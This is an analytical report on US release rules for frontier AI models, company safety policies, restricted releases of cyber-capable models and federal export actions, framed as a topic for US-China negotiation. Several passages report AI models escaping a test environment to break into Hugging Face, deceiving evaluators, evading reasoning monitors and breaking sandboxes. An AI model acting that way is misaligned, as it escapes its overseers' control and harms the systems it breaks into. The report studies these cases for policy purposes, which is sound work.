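# US rules for releasing frontier AI models as a subject of negotiation with China

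## What a release is and what a rule for it contains

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most of them, and the US government now influences which ones they release, to whom and when. The government has also told China that it expects to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November 2026 in remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). American release rules are therefore a possible subject of negotiation between the two governments, so it matters what such a rule contains and which parts of it another country might care about.

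### Four forms of availability

A release makes a model available to anyone outside the company that built it, and availability is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a scale with six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar scale with some finer steps, such as letting customers adjust a model for their own needs without giving them a copy. Four forms are enough for release rules.

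Every model is first used internally, by only the company's own staff and systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish internal use from development because a model in internal use already performs tasks and produces value, though only within the organisation that made it. Employees often use versions that outsiders never get, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and the company may let the model read its private code or start training runs. The company can switch the model off at any time.

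In a restricted release, the company gives access only to a chosen group, such as security teams or government agencies. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit software flaws. The chosen users normally reach the model through the company's servers, so the company can cut off their access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group because, if a problem turns up, the developer can update or shut down every running copy, and fewer people will have been exposed to it.

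With paid public access, any customer the company serves can use the model through a website or through an interface that lets the customer's own software send requests. The model stays on the company's machines, so the company can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. A government can also remove the model by administrative order, at any time and without notice, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out.

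Withdrawing a model does not undo distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Customers keep the answers they have already received and can still use them for training, and a competitor's model keeps what it has learned after the original goes offline. The US government accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of copying American models this way, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. The Chinese embassy in Washington has called such allegations baseless.

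The last form is open weights. A model's weights are the numerical values set by training, and a developer who publishes them lets anyone download, run and alter the model. People often call such models "open source", though most developers withhold the training code and data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes this kind of release as one-directional, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are out. The developer no longer sees who uses the model or for what. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training and share the altered copy, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

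Two facts complicate this picture. First, being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. The files of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and running it takes at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This reduces the concern about lone criminals but not about states. Second, defenders use open models too. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that when Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, investigated a break-in during the summer of 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned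 to a Chinese open-weight model.

A company can move through these forms of release in order, starting with its own staff, then a few partners, then paying customers, and perhaps then publishing the weights. It can repair most mistakes made in the early steps but can't reverse the publication of weights, so a sensible rule would require more evidence before that step than before the others. Few existing rules make that distinction clearly.

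### The six parts of a release rule

A release rule is any company policy, law, order or agreement that sets conditions for a release. Whatever its legal force, it must specify which models it covers, what testers examine, who decides, how long the decision may take, which users get access, and what the developer must do after release.

**Which models.** The older way to decide which models a rule covers is by the computing power used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) compares the two. Computing power is an attractive measure because a company can calculate it before training starts, but it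 measures the effort put into a model and is only loosely related to danger. Distillation lowers the cost of training a capable model, so a dangerous one may well stay under the threshold. A threshold meant to cover only frontier models also has to move as the frontier does, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses this difficulty.

The alternative is a threshold of measured ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using computing power only as a first filter and having abilities trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have ability thresholds in their safety policies. A classified test of cyber ability determines which models fall under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), the June 2026 order that set up a federal testing programme. An ability threshold is closer to the actual worry than a computing threshold, but nobody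 can apply it until the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. If the test is also secret, a developer cannot work out alone which side of the threshold its next model will fall on.

Coverage also depends on whether foreign models count. In August 2026 the White House told American companies that open-weight models from their Chinese rivals would stay outside the federal programme, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes requiring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model has passed American safety certification before they host it. This would work for companies that want to obey the law, but less well against someone who already has a copy.

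Pre-release testing examines what a model can do with its safeguards off and how hard the safeguards are to get past. If a model runs on the company's own servers, strong safeguards can justify releasing it even with a dangerous ability. Safeguards count for much less in open-weight models because users can remove them, so Tse and colleagues want the alarm levels for those models set lower.

A rule also has to specify how much its test covers. A test of cyber ability alone is quick and fairly concrete, but it would not catch a model that helps with biological weapons. MacCarthy proposes testing in three areas (cybersecurity, bioweapons and loss of human control), which would require agreement on how to measure each, and at least one has no settled measure. Testing the model by itself can also miss important risks. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher whom Hall interviewed, attributes much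 of the danger to the "harness", the surrounding software that lets a model run code and act by itself. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that a Chinese standards committee's latest safety guidance lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks.

**Who decides.** The company knows its model best and can decide fastest, but it earns money from releasing it. A government agency has no such interest and may know about threats that the company doesn't, but it needs skilled people and computing power. The main US testing agency has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. An agency can also use its power for purposes largely unrelated to safety, such as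 trade policy.

Several American bills would instead have licensed private bodies do the assessment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists an Ohio bill for a voluntary licence, a federal draft of June 2026, and the FRONTIER AI Act of July 2026, under which such a body would assess each large frontier developer every six months. Many of these bills acknowledge that there are no accepted standards yet for judging AI systems or the bodies that would assess them. Lee and Hedlin report that the FRONTIER AI Act has stalled in Congress.

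A rule may set a hold period, which is a fixed time between giving a model to a government or tester and releasing it. The June order provides for up to 30 days of government access before a company passes the model to its trusted partners. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may wait longer, since general release usually comes after the partner phase.

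If the company may release its model once the review period ends, it can plan, but an understaffed agency may run out of time and let a model through without finishing its review. If the company must wait for approval, the agency can block a model by not answering, and never has to give a reason. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, objects to fixed procedures altogether because he thinks a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption. His objection is stronger against writing particular tests into law than against setting a deadline, because a deadline doesn't go out of date in the way a test does.

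A release rule can limit access by users' nationality or role, or let the company decide who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that most existing thresholds concern what developers must do as models' abilities grow and have little to do with who may obtain those abilities.

Rules that restrict access by nationality are easy to write but hard to apply. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company shut everyone out to ensure it complied, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. MacCarthy describes how Chinese researchers use proxies abroad to reach American models, although the companies do not officially serve them. Sorting users by role also produces errors. Foerster finds that some companies give special access to researchers who study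 defence, while academics who study attacks find it much harder to get, even though defenders need to know about attacks.

The usual duties after release are to monitor use, report serious incidents, test again after changes, and repair or withdraw the model if necessary. Deadlines for reporting an incident vary. According to Kwon and Casper, California's SB 53 allows 15 days and New York's RAISE Act, also from 2025, allows 72 hours. A short deadline produces early but incomplete reports, while under a longer one the same flaw may hurt others before it is reported. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities to the government.

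Rules can require repeat testing at set intervals, as in the FRONTIER bill, or when the model changes, as in the EU's code of practice, which lets the developer judge which changes are big enough. Most of these duties can't be carried out once a model's weights are open, because the developer can't monitor or recall the copies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help at that stage if they target the right chokepoints.

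### An invented model under two rules

Suppose an American company has trained a model called Sextant that, without its safeguards, finds exploitable flaws in widely used software faster than most human experts. The safeguards make it refuse most requests for attacks, though a patient user can sometimes get around the refusals. Sextant and the two rules in the table are hypothetical.

| Part of the rule | Voluntary company policy | Government licence |
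|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The company's own ability threshold, which Sextant crosses | An ability threshold under a statute, which Sextant crosses |
| Tests | Company staff and a contractor test ability and safeguards | A government laboratory repeats these tests and adds secret ones |
| Decision | The chief executive, after hearing the safety team | A federal agency |
| Time | Six weeks planned, with no obligation to keep to them | Up to 60 days, and no release without an answer |
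| Users | Security firms at home and abroad, then all customers | Approved American organisations, with a new approval for each wider group |
| Later duties | The company monitors use and reports what it thinks fit | Incident reports within 72 hours; the agency can suspend the licence |

The two rules have similar results in the first weeks. Both apply to Sextant, both sets of testers find gaps in its safeguards, and both lead to a restricted release so that defenders can repair their software before attackers get the same tool. The only early difference is abroad, where a German security firm gets Sextant under the company policy but has to wait under the licence, even though its customers' software has the same flaws.

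In the third week a competitor puts a similar model on sale. Under its own policy, the company can cut the tests short, amend the policy and sell Sextant to everyone the following Monday. Under the licence, it has to wait, possibly until day 60. Neither side knows in week three whether the wait will do any good. If Sextant's safeguards are worse than the competitor's, a wait until day 60 gives the company more than five weeks to improve them. If they are as good, customers buy the competitor's model in the meantime and the risk is the same. A licence that covered both companies would avoid this, which is one reason a rule's reach matters as much as its strictness.

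Four months after general release, a researcher publishes a phrasing that reliably gets past Sextant's refusals. The company would probably fix this under either rule, since it has customers to keep. Under its own policy, it alone decides whether to take Sextant offline in the meantime and whether to tell the government. Under the licence, the agency learns of the flaw within three days and can suspend access. The agency can also overreact to a minor flaw and suspend a model that hospitals use for defence.

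The two rules differ most when the company wants to publish Sextant's weights, the one step that cannot be reversed. The chief executive can allow this under the voluntary policy simply by changing the policy. The licence requires a second decision-maker to approve it, which is probably the best argument for having a licence. Neither rule affects a foreign developer who publishes a model as strong as Sextant.

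The actual US arrangement falls between the two columns. The June order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the resulting framework voluntary in name only.

### Why internal use stays outside

In both versions of the example, the company has used Sextant internally since before the first test for release. A release rule does not prevent this, because it sets conditions only for giving outsiders access. Kwon and Casper trace this gap to product regulation, which assumes that risk comes from outside users and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

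Tying rules to release is practical because a release has a date and involves a definite version of a model. Zhao makes a similar point about China's rules for public AI services, which give the regulator an identifiable provider and a moment at which to impose conditions. By contrast, a model in internal use may change from week to week as the company retrains it and connects it to other systems, and no customer or journalist would see the changes.

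The gap matters because a model can be dangerous before its release. An experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. Internal versions also tend to have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than the ones on sale. During a hold period, a company can still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that develop them, so the strongest models would usually have the least outside scrutiny.

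Lawmakers can write separate duties for internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both address it and require quarterly summaries, but Kwon and Casper find that neither defines key terms such as "extensively" or provides for independent checks. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of 2025, has no means of enforcement for a system that stays inside the company, however capable it is. An agreement between governments that dealt only with release would also fail to cover such systems.

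### Where the two frontiers stand

American models lead in late 2026, but estimates of the margin vary. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware article of 27 November, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The article also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Z.AI's GLM 5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and it suggests that the overall gap may have grown to nine months as the US tightened access to chips and American companies made distillation harder.

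Estimates from earlier in the year range more widely. In May a US government test placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Mozilla's figure in September was 4.4 months. Bloomberg Intelligence found hardly any gap in October, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scoring 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

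Estimates of China's lag vary partly because the tests differ. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* links this difference to developers training towards the known questions, perhaps without meaning to. A difference of a few per cent on one benchmark can also hide months of work. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China has remained months behind throughout on broad measures of general ability. Together, the recent figures and the private tests make six to nine months the most plausible range, though all these comparisons leave out models still in internal use.

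The strongest American models are available only through their makers' servers, while Chinese companies have published the weights of many of their best models. An American release rule therefore deals mostly with decisions that a company or government can still reverse, while a Chinese rule would more often deal with irreversible ones. A 30-day hold on release equals between a ninth and a sixth of a lead of six to nine months, as measured by released models, but it need not delay work inside the companies.

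## How AI companies have decided what to release

AI companies set the first rules for releasing AI models themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued a short prompt in fluent English, but published only a much smaller version of it. The company cited "safety and security concerns" (quoted in kuber.studio, *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model*, 2026), fearing that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It published larger versions in May and August while looking for misuse, and released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of any.

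OpenAI could not recall these weights or stop others from building the same thing. In August, two recent Brown University graduates trained and published a copy of about the same size, after which OpenAI's delay kept very little from the public. Companies face the same limit with the far more capable models of 2026, because each can hold back only its own.

### How a test result becomes a decision

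The safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ in what their ability thresholds trigger and in who signs off.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a 2023 policy, tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder describes further "research categories", such as autonomous replication, for which the company does not yet have good enough tests. If a tracked ability reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it needs them during development too. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when told only the goal.

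OpenAI's staff write one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, makes the final decision. The 2025 revision also loosened the standard for release. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one.

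The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. A governance body inside the company must accept the safety case before the model's general release. For AI research abilities, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

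Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, at version 3.3 since May 2026, relies more on overall judgement. It covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, opportunities for a model to sabotage important work, and automated research. The threshold for automated research is met when AI contributes enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and when a new model is significantly more capable, it must explain how that model changes its assessment of the risks. Specialists write up the evidence, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic,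 2026).

In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy removed that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

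Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay development is conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it already had that freedom, and the clarification doesn't require it to pause.

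### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model that Anthropic assessed under the new policy, and the first that it documented in full without putting it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training pointed to unusually strong abilities, so the company for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting its staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect. On 7 April, Anthropic announced the model and said that it would not release it to the public.

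The main reason was Mythos Preview's skill at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning known flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 exploits and got partway in 29 more runs. The team also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, but Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

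The model also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. One of them, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack overnight and had a working one by morning. This matters more for misuse than the benchmark scores do, because a user no longer needs security expertise.

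The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a compromised page, and almost every success used the same two bugs. When the testers removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defences. The model failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Mythos Preview plainly improved on Opus 4.6 by a large margin, but it did not beat a well-defended network in any of these tests.

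Anthropic held the model back because it expected others to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to get a head start on repairs. Defenders needed the time because software maintainers had at that point fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to hold the model back, according to a footnote in the system card, and the assessment under that policy rated catastrophic risk as low.

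Anthropic gave access to the members of a defensive programme. *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic set the price at $25 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $125 per million output tokens, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Its systems monitored for misuse but did not block requests, because that would have interfered with the defenders' work.

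On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The original partners had by then found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone and said its new safeguards were robust enough.

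The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the design of Fable 5 partly explains them. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that this method also catches harmless requests, and said it affects under 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

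Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but without the cyber safeguards. The US government forced both models offline within days, then let Mythos 5 return for trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*).

Over seven months, access widened beyond the initial list of invited partners as later versions came out. In September Mythos 5.1 was still only for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, one for each field. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers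 outside the cyber programme could also use it through a product that scans their code for flaws.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

According to Parameter, OpenAI offered vetted defenders a specially tuned model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a week after the Mythos announcement. OpenAI's more important restricted release was GPT-6 Astra in September.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that it had also stopped part of its training for two weeks because of the early evidence on Astra and because another of its models had broken into Hugging Face. In further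 tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on an exploit-building benchmark and built a complete attack on a hardened browser, running commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. Based on these results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first Critical model on 1 September.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

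Anthropic had kept a whole class of model from the public for nine weeks, whereas OpenAI withheld mainly the most dangerous functions and did most of its waiting before the announcement. OpenAI could point to improved safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of defence would still have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. OpenAI's restrictions also followed from a written threshold, unlike Anthropic's, and that threshold applied to work inside the company as well as to release.

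Both companies ended up giving the public a model with strict safeguards and giving verified specialists the same model with looser ones. A release rule therefore has to specify which safeguards apply to which users, not just which models can be released. A foreign government would want to know which version its companies can obtain.

### Users by country and owner

OpenAI and Anthropic also offer their services only in listed countries. China is on neither list, and Chinese officials have complained about the exclusion. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group, for example, would lose access. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services,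 and that they could use Claude to train competing models. One of its executives told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

An ownership rule works on customers who sign contracts under their real names, but does much less against people who hide their identity. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. In February 2026 it accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

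Both attributions rest on account data that outsiders cannot inspect, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the second. But they fit MacCarthy's account of Chinese researchers reaching American models through proxies, and the companies would have little need for distillation classifiers if the bans worked. The bans probably make access harder and keep Chinese firms from building products openly on American models, but they have not stopped people in China from using the models.

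### Evaluators inside the companies

For most of this period, outsiders tested a model only when its developer invited them. The research groups METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, as did government bodies. Anthropic reportedly left the UK's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, the first time it had done so for one of its models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Help Net Security reports that the institute was again among the testers for version 5.2.

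In autumn 2026 both companies went further and gave evaluators ongoing access. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

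OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which set out agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Even a short delay could matter if it pushed a critical finding past the model's release date.

Unlike a bank examiner, METR does not report to an authority that can order a company to change its conduct. Its main recourse is to publish its findings. Still, this kind of access could extend to models that companies use internally.

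### The case for company discretion and the case against

Speed is the best argument for leaving these decisions to companies. OpenAI issued a public warning and added new controls within a day of an internal finding, and an agency with a review procedure probably couldn't match that. Companies also notice things that rules have not foreseen. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what it saw in six weeks of use and testing. Its own policy didn't require the restriction, so a law that copied the policy wouldn't have required it either.

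The argument from knowledge is weakening, though. Anthropic admits that Mythos Preview scores at or near the maximum on many of its most objective tests, that its assessments increasingly rely on subjective judgement, and that it found some oversights in its evaluation late. OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misconduct, and that it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI still released Astra, partly because it broke safety restrictions less often in other tests. No outside body had a vote on the release, though one might well have agreed to it.

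An obvious objection is that companies face commercial pressure to release their models, and their own statements support this. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment, and OpenAI's policy takes into account what rivals have already released. Holding back Mythos Preview put Anthropic at relatively little commercial disadvantage, because in April no competitor had a model that had shown the same abilities and Anthropic could still charge its partners. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, and OpenAI had one in about three.

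Companies can show some restraint despite competition. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks in August while Anthropic was selling Fable 5. But a delay of weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause. The companies also seem to doubt that they can show much more restraint alone, since OpenAI's leaders proposed common capability limits in November and Anthropic offered to collaborate in December.

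The other objection is that a company can rewrite its rules. Anthropic's policy has gone through eight versions since September 2023, four of them in 2026. Some of the changes were sensible. In 2024, for instance, the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The February 2026 change was far more serious. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers regard it as a broken commitment, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

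That last conclusion is too strong, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview only six weeks after dropping the pledge. On this record, company discretion has worked tolerably well for short delays and reversible steps, but it offers little assurance about what a company will do when waiting becomes expensive. This is a serious defect in talks with another government, because Washington cannot promise Beijing that Anthropic or OpenAI will keep a policy that it could change the following month.

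## How the US government came to influence releases

In June 2026 the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market for almost three weeks and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model. Congress had passed no law for this purpose. Officials used an export-control power meant for goods and technology that leave the country against Anthropic, while OpenAI complied with a request. Both actions came within weeks of an executive order that disclaims any licensing, so people still disagree about what the government can require of a company.

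### From mandatory reports to voluntary tests

The first federal rule was President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results, but it gave no agency the power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

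Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. Under Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let an institute in the Commerce Department test their models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It can test a model and publish the results, but it cannot restrict the model.

The White House weakened CAISI while the government's influence over releases was growing. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign in April 2026, days after he started. In May they made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop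 publishing its assessments. CAISI kept testing models internally, but the public lost its main official source of information on what the models could do.

### The executive order of 2 June

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April set off the push for a federal review, and some officials spoke publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. A draft order in May would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Trump withdrew it on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The order he signed on 2 June, before any talks with China about releases, allows up to 30 days.

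The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified cyber test and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it first, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it next.

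The order lacks much of what a release rule normally contains. Companies do not have to take part. It does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find, and it has no criteria for selecting trusted partners, as A&O Shearman point out. Its test covers only cyber ability, not biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* adds that the review may be too short to find some risks, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract attackers.

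Under the order's licensing clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only the section that creates the framework, though many readers have assumed it goes further. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets it as ruling out an FDA for AI. Another part of the order preserves whatever powers agencies already hold under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

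### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

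The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter. Export regulations let the Commerce Department confidentially notify a single company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence, without issuing a general rule. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls applying one to the use of an AI model unprecedented.

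The letter covered only foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Citizens and lawful permanent residents could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut them out too because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", a statement quoted in the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Americans therefore lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, although the government had not banned them from using it. A company that checked its users' nationality could have kept its American customers, so any company that expects another such letter now has a reason to start checking.

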